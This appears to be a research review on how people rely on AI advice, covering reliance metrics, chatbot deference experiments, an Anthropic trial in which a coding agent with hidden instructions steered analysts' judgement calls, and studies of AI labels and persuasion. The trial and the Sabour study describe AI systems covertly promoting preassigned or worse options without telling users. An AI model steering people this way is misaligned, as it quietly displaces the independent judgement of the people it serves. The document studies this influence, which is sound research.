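| Average trust, out of 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |

The highlighting raised RAIR by about 9 points (p = 0.05) without significantly changing RSR. Average trust barely changed, so a questionnaire alone would not have detected the change in behaviour.

In the verdict-only group, people switched to the AI's answer in 28.1% of the cases where it was wrong and they had been right, and in 29.6% of the cases where it was right and they had been wrong. They were therefore mostly reluctant to change their answers, and their choices show almost no ability to tell good advice from bad. Schemmer and colleagues, however, interpret the first rate, which corresponds to an RSR of 71.9%, as a sign that people were good at recognising wrong advice. With highlighting, people switched in 30.5% of the cases where the AI was wrong and 38.9% of the cases where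 it was right, a modest improvement.

An intervention can also raise one measure and lower the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples led to a higher RAIR than explanations that only listed the important features. But people who saw examples had a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation. With RAIR alone, the examples could have looked like a clear success.

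Scoring responses to good and bad advice together causes a similar problem, because if an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will raise the overall score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

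### No agreed definition of over-reliance

Researchers have not settled on one set of measures. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found three approaches. Ten studies used the "traditional" view, which compares only the AI's advice and the person's final answer. Another ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. Two used a "dominance" view, which judges reliance by whether the AI's influence on the person was beneficial or detrimental.

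The choice of approach can greatly change the result. The traditional approach counts every wrong final answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person would have given that answer anyway. The user in the example gave 7 such answers on the 10 questions where the AI was wrong, so the over-reliance rate is 70% instead of 57%. The under-reliance rate falls from 33% to 10% because its denominator becomes all 90 questions where the AI was right.

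"Over-reliance" can describe a mistake in one paper and a success in another. Suppose a doctor misses a tumour, sees correct advice from an AI and changes the diagnosis. Under the traditional view, this is appropriate reliance, and Schemmer and colleagues call it correct AI reliance. Under the dominance view, it is "beneficial over-reliance".

Studies also differ in which measures they report. Of the 22 studies, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported over-reliance and only eight reported under-reliance. Ten reported RAIR and nine reported RSR, so at least one reported RAIR without RSR. Eight reported the agreement fraction, which on its own can't distinguish people who followed the AI's advice from people who would have given the same answer anyway.

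The studies' methods are more alike, which limits how far their results apply. Twenty used a two-step design, and twenty tested laypeople or online workers, often on tasks unrelated to their expertise. Seven only simulated the AI. Raees and Papangelis also note that most of the measures come from tasks where a person accepts or rejects a single verdict. But a chatbot's answer may be partly right and partly wrong, and a user may adopt only part of it.

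For now, the most useful data a study can publish are the counts for all eight combinations, because readers can calculate any of these measures from them.

### Following too often and following at the wrong times

People can misuse advice by following it too often or too rarely, or by following it on the wrong questions. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of ten yes-or-no decisions on which an AI is right seven times. A person who follows the AI on seven of them would be right on all ten if they rejected the three wrong recommendations, but on only four if they rejected three correct ones.

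How often people follow an AI limits how accurate their decisions can be. By Schoeffer and colleagues' formula, a person making yes-or-no decisions can be more accurate than an AI only if they follow it more often than 2 × (the AI's accuracy) − 100%. This threshold is 80% for an AI that is right 90% of the time and 98% for one that is right 99% of the time, so a person has very little room to improve on the more accurate AI's answers by overruling it.

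Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate the two problems by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker. They were responding to a contradiction in earlier research. People working with an AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow it too little. Yet researchers who examine the individual mistakes often find that most come from following wrong advice, which suggests that people follow it too much.

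The framework measures how often the person follows the AI when the two initially disagree. Guo and colleagues call this the reliance level. The user in the example ended up with the AI's answer on 22 of 34 such questions, or 65%. The framework then compares four scores, here out of 100:

1. **The rational baseline is 90.** This is the score from always choosing the AI or always choosing the person's first answer, whichever is better.
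2. **The rational benchmark is 97.** An ideal decision-maker sees the question and both answers, and picks the answer that is more likely to be right. If the information is good enough to get every choice right, the only mistakes are the three questions on which both answers are wrong.
3. **The mis-reliant benchmark is 92.** This ideal decision-maker must follow the AI exactly as often as the user did, on 22 of the 34 disagreements. All 22 go to questions on which the AI is right, so the score is 63 + 22 + 7.
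4. **The user's actual score is 84.**

The user falls 13 questions short of the rational benchmark. Five of those (97 − 92) are *reliance loss*, from following the AI too often or too rarely. The other eight (92 − 84) are *discrimination loss*, from following it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most that combining the person and the AI could add, here 97 − 90 = 7 questions. This gives a reliance loss of 0.71 and a discrimination loss of 1.14. A total above 1 means the user did worse than the baseline.

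This resolves the contradiction. The ideal decision-maker would follow the AI on 27 of the 34 disagreements, or 79%, so the user followed it too rarely overall. But the user also followed it on four of the seven disagreements where it was wrong. Someone who followed the AI on 22 of the 34 disagreements, chosen at random, would score about 83, so the user was barely better than chance at telling good advice from bad. Advising this user to trust the AI more would address only the smaller problem of following it too rarely.

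The benchmark is the weakest part of the framework, because it depends on how much information the questions contain. If the questions contain no clues about when the AI is wrong, even an ideal decision-maker can't do better than following it every time. The benchmark would then be 90 instead of 97, and it would be unfair to blame the user for missing the AI's mistakes. Guo and colleagues estimate an upper limit by assuming the decision-maker knew the experiment's results in advance. They estimate a lower limit by grouping similar questions, so that the decision-maker learns only general patterns. Their published results use the upper limit, which can exaggerate people's failures, but they report reaching the same conclusions with the lower limit.

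Guo and colleagues reanalysed several well-known experiments, including one by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered questions from an American law school admission test with help from an AI of similar ability. Explanations raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the original researchers suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but found that this reduced their accuracy very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Explanations that help people notice when an AI is likely to be wrong would therefore improve accuracy more than general warnings to trust it less.

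In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people judged hotel reviews with help from an AI that was much better at the task than they were. Even an ideal decision-maker would have scored only slightly higher than someone who always followed the AI, so the experiment could not have shown people and AI together doing much better than the AI alone.

### Deference to a chatbot

Much of this research used simple classifiers that give a verdict and perhaps highlight a few words. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested a chatbot that participants could choose to consult. Across three experiments, 1,372 participants completed 9,593 trials, each consisting of one person answering one question.

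The questions came from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. Each participant got seven questions and could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o in a chat window. For each question, a randomly chosen hidden instruction made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

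The first experiment included 359 of the paper's 1,372 participants, of whom 121 had no AI and 238 had the chatbot. People without AI answered 45.8% of questions correctly. Those with the chatbot answered 71.0% correctly when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. A correct AI therefore raised accuracy by 25 percentage points, and a faulty one lowered it by 14 (15 in the paper's abstract).

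In the study, when people chose to consult the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they followed that answer 79.8% of the time. They consulted it on 52.8% of the questions for which it had a wrong answer, so they followed its wrong answer on about 42% of all those questions (0.528 × 0.798).

Even the 80% overstates deference, because some of the people who appeared to follow the chatbot would have made the same mistake without it. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one that people find tempting anyway, and people without AI got 54% of the questions wrong. Shaw and Nave did not ask participants for an answer before they used the chatbot, so the 80% can't be separated into deference and coincidental agreement.

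The comparison with the no-AI group gives a rough estimate of how many people who gave the chatbot's wrong answer would have been right without it. If the chat window made no difference when people left it unopened, the whole 14.3-point loss came from the 52.8% of questions where they opened it, so the loss on those questions was about 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528). By this estimate, only about a third of those who gave the wrong answer would otherwise have been right. The effect is still large, but much smaller than 80% suggests. The same calculation for correct advice gives a gain of about 46 points when people consulted the chatbot.

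People with the chatbot also reported higher confidence, at 77% on average compared with 65% without AI. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the chatbot gave them more wrong answers. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. However, participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the test, so their experience with the chatbot may have affected the trust they reported.

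The second experiment had 485 participants, some of whom had only 30 seconds per question. On a question answered without AI, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under time pressure, people who used the chatbot at least twice got 71.3% of questions right when it was correct, but 12.1% when it was wrong.

### Incentives and feedback

The third experiment tested whether people would be more careful if they had a reason to be. About half of the 450 participants received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. The rest got neither the rewards nor the feedback.

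| | No incentives or feedback | Incentives and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice, when they consulted the AI | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed wrong advice, when they consulted the AI | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Accuracy on a question without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

People with incentives and feedback rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for people without them, and followed right advice slightly more often. The gap between how often they followed right and wrong advice was 35 points, compared with about 8 for the others. In Guo and colleagues' terms, this is better discrimination and not just a lower reliance level.

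However, incentives and feedback did not appear to reduce the harm from a faulty AI. Without them, accuracy was about 12 points lower with a faulty AI than with no AI. With them, it was about 19 points lower. Incentives and feedback also made people much better at answering on their own, so there were more right answers that a faulty AI could change to wrong ones. Each participant answered only one question without AI, so the increase from 12 to 19 points could be due to chance.

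The experiment cannot separate the effects of the money and the feedback, because participants got both or neither. The feedback may well have caused most of the effect, since the chatbot was wrong about half the time and participants who got feedback could see this after a few questions. Ordinary users rarely find out so quickly that an answer was wrong. Participants without feedback had much less reason to doubt the chatbot, so their deference was not necessarily irrational.

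### Deference and "cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave describe their results as evidence of "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Across all three experiments, when people consulted a chatbot that was wrong, they followed it in 73.2% of trials, all of which Shaw and Nave count as surrender. They rejected its answer and got the question right in 19.7%, and rejected it but still got the question wrong in 7.1%.

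The data don't fully support the label "surrender". It would apply even to people who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing, or who had already settled on the same wrong answer and only wanted to check it. The broader theory is even harder to test this way. Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where both researchers work, presents the study to managers as evidence that AI has become a third mode of human thinking, as influential as intuition and deliberation. The experiments show that access to a chatbot strongly affects people's answers, but a calculator that was secretly wrong half the time might have the same effect. To measure scrutiny, researchers could ask for a first answer before the chat window opens, then record whether people check the chatbot's working before they change their minds.

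## Deference on judgement calls

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, so researchers can't count it when none of the options is wrong. Suppose an analyst is measuring whether an advice service makes farms more productive. The analyst can count every farm equally, which shows what the service does for a typical farmer, or give more weight to farms that produce more, which shows what it does for the total harvest. A competent analyst could defend either choice. If an AI recommends equal weighting and the analyst agrees, RAIR and RSR can't score that decision, because both depend on knowing which answer was right.

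The follow rate doesn't require a right answer, but it would include analysts who would have counted farms equally without the advice. Asking people for their answer before they see the advice helps only if they have one, and many people don't have one on a judgement call.

Researchers can solve this by flipping a coin for each participant and instructing the AI to favour whichever option comes up. The AI's preference then doesn't depend on the evidence or the analyst's own taste, so if people choose equal weighting more often when the AI favours it, the AI must have caused the difference. The *lean effect* is the share of people who choose an option when the AI favours it, minus the share who choose it when the AI favours the alternative.

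### A trial with 50 analysts

Companies that give their experts AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on a computer) usually assume that the agent does the labour and the expert makes the important decisions. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a test of this assumption, reported in full in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect, to analyse data with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

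The client was an invented farming cooperative with a voluntary advice service for its members. Its board wanted to know whether to expand the service or close it, and would expand it if the service raised productivity by about 3% to 4%. The board had not defined productivity. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the two options for each of the five decisions.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
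|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare how farms changed over time, with and without the service | Compare farms' results directly, adjusting for other differences |
| Farms covered | Those enrolled in the service | All members |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count by how much they produce |
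| Recommendation | Expand the service | Close it |

According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a sensational Chinese news report on the trial, each analytical choice could move the service's estimated benefit by several percentage points. An analyst could therefore move the estimate across the board's threshold without making a mistake.

A separate coin flip for each decision determined which option the participant's agent favoured. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, not to falsify any data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants weren't told that the agent had an assigned preference, and none of them guessed that it did.

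On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. The lean effect, or "flip rate" in the paper, was 72 percentage points (p < 0.001).

### Why 86% does not mean that 86% of decisions were swayed

The lean effect and the follow rate express the same result on different scales. In an invented example, 200 analysts decide how to weight the farms. The agent favours equal weighting with 100 of them, and 90 choose it. It favours weighting by production with the other 100, and 82 choose that, while 18 choose equal weighting. The lean effect is the difference between the two groups in the share choosing equal weighting, which is 90% − 18% = 72 points. The follow rate is the share of all analysts who chose what the agent favoured, which is (90 + 82) / 200 = 86%.

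More generally, let *a* be the share who choose equal weighting when the agent favours it, and *b* the share who choose it when the agent favours the alternative. The follow rate is *a* in one half of the sample and 1 − *b* in the other half, so:

follow rate = ½*a* + ½(1 − *b*) = ½ + ½(*a* − *b*) = ½ + ½ × lean effect

A lean effect of 0.72 gives a follow rate of 0.5 + 0.36 = 0.86. The formula requires two options and a fair coin. An agent with no influence would still have a follow rate of 50%, because a coin flip matches any choice half the time.

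A follow rate of 86% therefore includes a good deal of chance agreement. If nobody picks an option just to defy the agent, then in 72% of decisions the analyst would have chosen whichever option the agent favoured. In the other 28%, the analyst would have chosen the same option regardless, and the coin matched that choice half the time. Those chance matches make up 14% of all decisions, which brings the total to 86%. If some people did defy the agent, the 72% figure would be higher, but it could not exceed 86%.

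Fewer than 72% of the decisions would have gone differently without the agent's preference. An analyst who would follow the agent either way would still have picked one of the options alone, and the coin lands on that option half the time. The agent's preference therefore changed about 36% of the decisions, or 72 out of 200, assuming that people who ignored it would have chosen the same way working alone. That is still a very large effect for a coin flip to have on professional work, but the "86% of decisions controlled by AI" reported in some headlines is more than double the likely figure.

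### People who had already taken a side

Some participants stated a view before the agent did. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, reports that 60% of people who had taken a side switched when the agent argued against them. The switching rate rose by 53 percentage points when the agent disagreed rather than agreed (p < 0.001), which implies that about 7% switched when it agreed.

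This comparison matters because people who had taken a side weren't just waiting for someone to decide for them. But it uses far fewer decisions than the main result. The agent gave its opinion before the participant on 77% of the 200 decisions, so participants spoke first on at most about 46.

### The final recommendation

The agent's preference had a weaker and less certain effect on whether people recommended expanding the service, estimated at 17 percentage points (p = 0.069). If the agent had no influence, a difference this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Herdagdelen and colleagues also tested whether the agent could lead people to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate, such as expanding a service that had missed the board's threshold. That effect was 23 points (p = 0.110). Neither result meets the usual standard of p < 0.05.

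One reason is that each participant made four analytical decisions but only one recommendation, so there were 50 observations instead of 200. Another is that the recommendation was less of a judgement call. Participants already had an estimate and a threshold to compare it with, so the agent had to argue against that comparison as well as the participant's own view. According to 新智元, participants could also recommend a one-year trial of the service, so the formula linking the follow rate to the lean effect doesn't apply here.

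The agent may have had more influence on the recommendation through the earlier steps. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues used the agent's assigned preferences on the four analytical decisions to predict whether each person would recommend expansion or closure. The predictions were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Someone who steers the choice of measure, method and weighting may therefore be able to influence the conclusion without discussing it. But the four preferences, each assigned at random from two options, have 16 possible combinations, with only about three participants for each. A pattern in so small a sample can easily look stronger than it is, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

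### The analysts without AI

Another 11 people did the analysis without AI. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, says that 55% of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for people using the agent.

The 55% is six flawed analyses out of 11, with a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 83%. 新智元 also reports that these 11 people chose to work without AI. If so, they may have differed from the others in ways that affected their work, and the trial can't show that the agent caused the improvement. The lean effect doesn't have this weakness, because everyone in that comparison had the agent and a coin flip decided their group.

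The comparison helps explain the deference, because an analyst who sees an agent write working code in minutes has some reason to trust it. That trust is less justified on a judgement call, since avoiding coding errors doesn't require knowing whether the board cares more about land or money.

### What participants said afterwards

After the task, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately. When asked to justify them, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. In the ratings, 52% considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Participants who had followed the agent on every decision were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

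Each of these figures has a more ordinary explanation than self-deception by the participants. An analyst who justifies a method to a board normally gives the reasons for it and leaves out who suggested it, so failing to mention the agent is different from denying its influence. Repeating the agent's argument is also weak evidence that the argument caused the choice, because someone who had already settled on an option would borrow the best available wording. The question about ownership concerned the recommendation, on which the agent's direct effect was small and uncertain, so a person could truthfully say "the recommendation was mine" after taking all four analytical choices from the agent.

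Even so, the answers are bad evidence of how much the agent influenced people. A manager who read only the written justifications would have seen the agent mentioned in 15% of them and might have inferred that it hardly mattered. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

Experts also misjudge what influences them when no AI is involved. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers showed estate agents and undergraduates property listings with altered asking prices. The agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, but the prices affected their valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted being influenced, while the agents mostly denied it and credited their professional judgement.

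Users' ratings of the AI are no better as a warning sign. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, one option was clearly best and some chatbots secretly promoted a worse one, yet most people still liked those chatbots. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that, for financial decisions, 87% and 79% of users called the two chatbots with a hidden aim helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. If people don't notice bad advice when a better option is in front of them, they are even less likely to notice a slant towards one of two good options.

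### Persuasion, indifference or saved effort

The lean effect measures how much the agent's preference mattered, but it doesn't explain why. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants "were persuaded or went along". There are at least three possibilities:

- **Persuasion.** The analyst considered the agent's argument and found it convincing.
- **Indifference.** The analyst had no preference between two good options, and the agent's opinion broke the tie.
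- **Saved effort.** The analyst might have preferred the other option, or would have after some thought, but going along was quicker.

Choosing the option an agent favours is clearly deference only when the person is indifferent or wants to save effort, since someone convinced by a good argument isn't choosing it just because the agent favoured it.

The switching result suggests persuasion, since these participants had already taken a side. It doesn't prove persuasion, because people can give up a weakly held view just to get on with the job. On 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, which suggests indifference. They knew the statistics but were new to farming. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), which tested AI agents meant to represent people's preferences, notes that people are unlikely to hold strong views on unfamiliar scenarios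 and often answer the same question differently when asked again.

Indifference would have been a mistake here. The choices could determine whether the cooperative kept its service, so an analyst who didn't mind which measure to use probably hadn't worked out what depended on it.

There is also evidence that people use agents to save effort and understand less as a result. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while using an agent for a data science task that a large American company gives its job applicants. The people who handed over the most work got further through the task, but their solutions were invalid more often. Experts tended to break the task into parts and check the agent's work, so they finished less of it. The study was small and answers to its task could be objectively wrong, so it shows only that the trade-off exists.

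A larger trial could separate the three explanations by changing one thing at a time. The table gives the result that each explanation predicts.

| Change to the trial | If persuasion | If indifference | If saved effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent states its preference without reasons | Lean effect shrinks | Little change | Little change |
| The agent prepares working code for both options | Little change | Little change | Lean effect shrinks |
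| Participants say beforehand how strongly they prefer an option | Even some strong preferences change | Only people with no preference follow the agent | People follow despite a preference, mostly when resisting takes work |
| Participants choose again a week later, without the agent | They keep the agent's option and can defend it | Their choices are close to random | They return to their own preference |

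Changing the agent's reasons is probably the most informative variation and the one that needs the fewest resources. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* used a related design for everyday dilemmas. Each participant met three chatbots. One matched both the decision the participant's values favoured and the reasons behind it, another matched only the decision, and the third matched only the reasons. Participants then said which they would consult, let draft a message, or let act for them. The experiment measured which adviser people prefer, not how much an adviser influences them, but it shows that researchers can vary a recommendation and its reasons separately.

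The answers would probably differ between decisions, and even between people making the same decision. For a company that treats an analyst's signature as a second opinion, deferring out of indifference or to save effort is the more serious problem, because in both cases nobody has judged the question independently.

### How far the result applies

Fifty people are enough to establish that the lean effect is large. Even if each person's four decisions were so alike that they gave no more information than one, a rough calculation puts the 95% confidence interval at about 53 to 91 points. IT之家 reports that experience, education, self-rated skill and trust in AI did not reliably weaken the effect, but a trial this small could detect only very large differences in resistance.

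Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan, publishing in advance which comparisons they would make. Registration stops researchers from trying many analyses and reporting whichever looks best. However, they registered the plan only after the first 17 participants, about a third of the total, had started. The late registration hardly affects the 72-point result, which would be difficult to produce by choosing convenient statistics, but it is a reason for more caution about borderline results such as the 17 points on the recommendation.

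The agent's preference was also artificial, because hidden instructions told it to take a side. An ordinary user's agent has no such instructions and might present both options more evenly. The agent in the trial rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently. Its statements were honest, so by most definitions this was not manipulation, but participants had no way of knowing that they were hearing only one side. The lean effect is therefore evidence of what happens when an agent argues for an option, but little evidence of how often agents do so.

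Agents have preferences of their own. KIberblick reports that when the researchers ran the agent without an assigned preference, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If 100 teams used that agent on a question that would otherwise split them evenly, and it argued as firmly as the one in the trial, about 86 would choose the same option. A reader could easily mistake their agreement for 86 independent confirmations.

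Human analysts' preferences vary much more. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) discusses a study in which many teams analysed the same data on whether immigration reduces support for social policy. The teams' views on immigration influenced their methods, and through them their results. When two AI coding agents were told to hold an anti-immigration view, their results barely changed, and they changed different methods from those that human opponents of immigration had changed. Telling an agent to hold an opinion therefore imitates human bias poorly. Anthropic's trial avoided this problem by assigning preferences about the methods themselves.

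The trial also had no human adviser for comparison. People tend to stay close to the first suggestion they hear, which psychologists call anchoring, so a confident colleague who spoke first on most decisions might have had a similar effect. Unlike that colleague, an AI model could be advising thousands of other teams at the same time.

### Proposed remedies

Herdagdelen and colleagues propose that agents ask for the user's view before giving their own, or present the best argument for each option. They also want agents to point out judgement calls as they arise. Organisations, they propose, should decide which of these calls need a person's own judgement and allow time for it. Turner suggests writing such rules into the file of standing instructions that a coding agent reads before it starts work.

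Asking people for their view first would probably help less than it sounds. People who had taken a side were still 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent opposed them than when it agreed. With two options, that difference is a lean effect, equivalent to a follow rate of about 77% instead of 86%. People who volunteer a view also presumably hold it more firmly than people who give one because a program asked.

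Presenting both sides looks more promising, because it addresses what the agent in the trial left out. But an agent with a preference could write a better argument for one option without anyone noticing. No agent in the trial argued both sides, so the effect of doing so is unknown. Researchers could measure it by using the same coin flip to assign the agent a preference, having it present both options, and seeing how much of the 72 points remains.

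## How users' expectations affect the results

An *expectation effect* is a change in a person's response caused by what they believe about the AI rather than by what it says. For example, suppose two investors read the same message from a chatbot recommending shares. One buys because she believes the chatbot has read every company report, while the other doesn't because he believes it is trying to sell something for whoever built it. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) warn in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that researchers may attribute persuasion to an AI's arguments when it depends on how users see the AI.

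Random assignment doesn't remove the effect of users' expectations. Only one group hears an AI talk about the shares, so beliefs about AI affect only that group's answers. Even if the control group chats with the same AI about gardening, those users have no reason to apply their trust in AI to the shares.

### The same words under different labels

Researchers can isolate the effect of people's beliefs about an author by keeping the author the same and changing what they tell people about it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments of this kind by Tomaino and S. Jung. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model instructed to argue against their view. Some believed they were talking to an AI chatbot, and others believed they were talking to another participant. Those who thought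 their partner was an AI argued back less and were more persuaded.

Tomaino attributes the effect to people seeing little point in arguing with something that can't change its mind. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people, and many described its position as fixed in advance. Tomaino's summary gives the direction of the effect but no sample sizes or effect sizes, so we can't tell from it how much of a chatbot's influence comes from this expectation.

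Other experiments with the same basic design found no effect or the opposite effect. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o argued with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another belief that experts reject, and was introduced as either an AI or an "expert". In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4 argued with people who believed conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Some of the 554 participants thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker.

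Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested written messages about public policy, rather than conversations, on 1,601 Americans. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a campaign's chatbot, with or without a prominent label identifying it as AI.

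| Experiment | Labels compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tomaino | AI or another participant | "AI" persuaded more |
| Boissin and colleagues | AI or expert | No significant difference |
| Ballot and colleagues | AI or human | "AI" moved beliefs 7 points, "human" 13 |
| Gallegos and colleagues | AI, policy expert or no label | About 10 points on average, with no significant difference between labels |
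| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | AI or no label | 13.1 points with the label, 12.6 without |

### Why these experiments disagree

One likely reason is that the experiments compared AI with different kinds of people. A random participant probably knows no more about exercise than anyone else, whereas an expert is expected to know a lot. The results in the first two rows of the table are compatible if people rank an AI above a stranger and roughly level with an expert.

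The effect of users' expectations also depends on the subject. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) found that a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 10.9 points when it could use evidence, but by only 3.8 points when its instructions ruled out evidence and reasoned argument. Where persuasion depends mostly on evidence, users' beliefs about the source have less influence. Facts can't settle whether to exercise at dawn or at dusk, so on that question it makes more difference whether the user is willing to argue.

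Neither reason explains Ballot and colleagues' result. A communication student is no expert on vaccines, and the conversations were about factual claims, yet the human label was nearly twice as effective. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have grown warier of chatbots and are especially wary of them on health. Participants did rate the "AI" as less neutral than the "human", but only after the conversation, so the persuasion may have affected the ratings. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how much they reported arguing back, which counts against Tomaino's explanation, at least for health.

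The researchers also excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. If sceptical people are harder to persuade, this made the human label look more effective than it was. The exclusions probably don't explain the whole gap, though, because by a rough calculation, those 87 people would have had to become about 5 points more confident in their conspiracy theories for it to disappear.

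The British experiment tested the effect of labelling a chatbot as an AI. Between 98% and 99% of people in every group knew that they were talking to an AI, so the label could change few people's beliefs about that. Among those who saw no label, 29.5% remembered seeing one. The result suggests that Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which since 2 August 2026 has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, may do little to make chatbots less persuasive. But it doesn't show what would have happened if people had believed that the chatbot was human.

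Labels seem to matter more for images than for text. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports that labelling AI-generated images reduced belief in the claims they implied by 0.21 to 0.25 standard deviations. An image persuades partly by appearing to record something that happened, and the label removes that support. The quality of a written argument, such as one for importing cheaper drugs, doesn't depend on who wrote it.

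Many older studies found that readers were more sceptical of a text labelled as AI-written than of the same text credited to a person. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes this as a common finding. However, several of these studies asked people to judge the messages, and Gallegos and colleagues note that such judgements don't necessarily match how much a message changes people's views. For example, a reader can dislike a machine writing health advice and still follow the advice.

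The experiments do not provide a single figure for correcting other studies for the effect of believing that a partner is an AI. The correction could go in either direction, depending on the subject and what the AI is compared with.

### What people think the AI wants

What people believe about an AI's motives has had a more consistent effect than whether they believe it is an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group both the AI label and the chatbot's instructions, which told it what position to argue for and to hide its goal. The chatbot's effect in this group was 6.3 points, about half its effect in the other groups. People in this group also argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, although the chatbot had the same instructions in all three groups.

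In DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception they held, such as a belief in the benefits of rent control, with GPT-4.1. Before the conversation, some read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with one of that party's politicians. The warned participants' agreement with the misconception fell by 0.86 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.20 points for those who got no warning, so the warning reduced the AI's effect by 28%. Warned participants also wrote and argued more. This is the reverse of Tomaino's pattern, but both results fit the idea that people who argue back are harder to persuade.

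*Just the Facts* found no clear effect from telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand report that belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 9.1 points with this warning and 10.9 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. This may not contradict both results, because only 132 people got the warning and the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points. It would probably have missed a 28% reduction, which would be about 3 points. The warning was also milder, since "the AI will try to persuade you" is less alarming than a copied instruction to conceal the attempt.

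These results make it harder to compare open and covert persuasion. In the eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues, for example, people in the open conversation could see what the chatbot was doing, so its large effect came despite any resistance that knowledge caused.

### Placebo effects

Patients can improve after taking a placebo, a treatment with no active ingredient, because they expect to. Expectations about AI can have a similar effect. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) gave people word puzzles and told them that an adaptive AI would support them on some. There was no AI, and the puzzles were equally hard throughout. People expected to do better with the AI's support, and afterwards still thought it had helped. Those with higher expectations also solved more puzzles, though this may be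 because confident people are better at puzzles.

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, tried to produce the opposite effect. They attached electrodes to 64 people and asked them to identify letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. Supposedly, an AI used the readings to adjust the pace in one half of the task and was switched off in the other. About half the participants read that the system had improved earlier users' performance, and the rest read that it had made them perform worse and feel more stressed.

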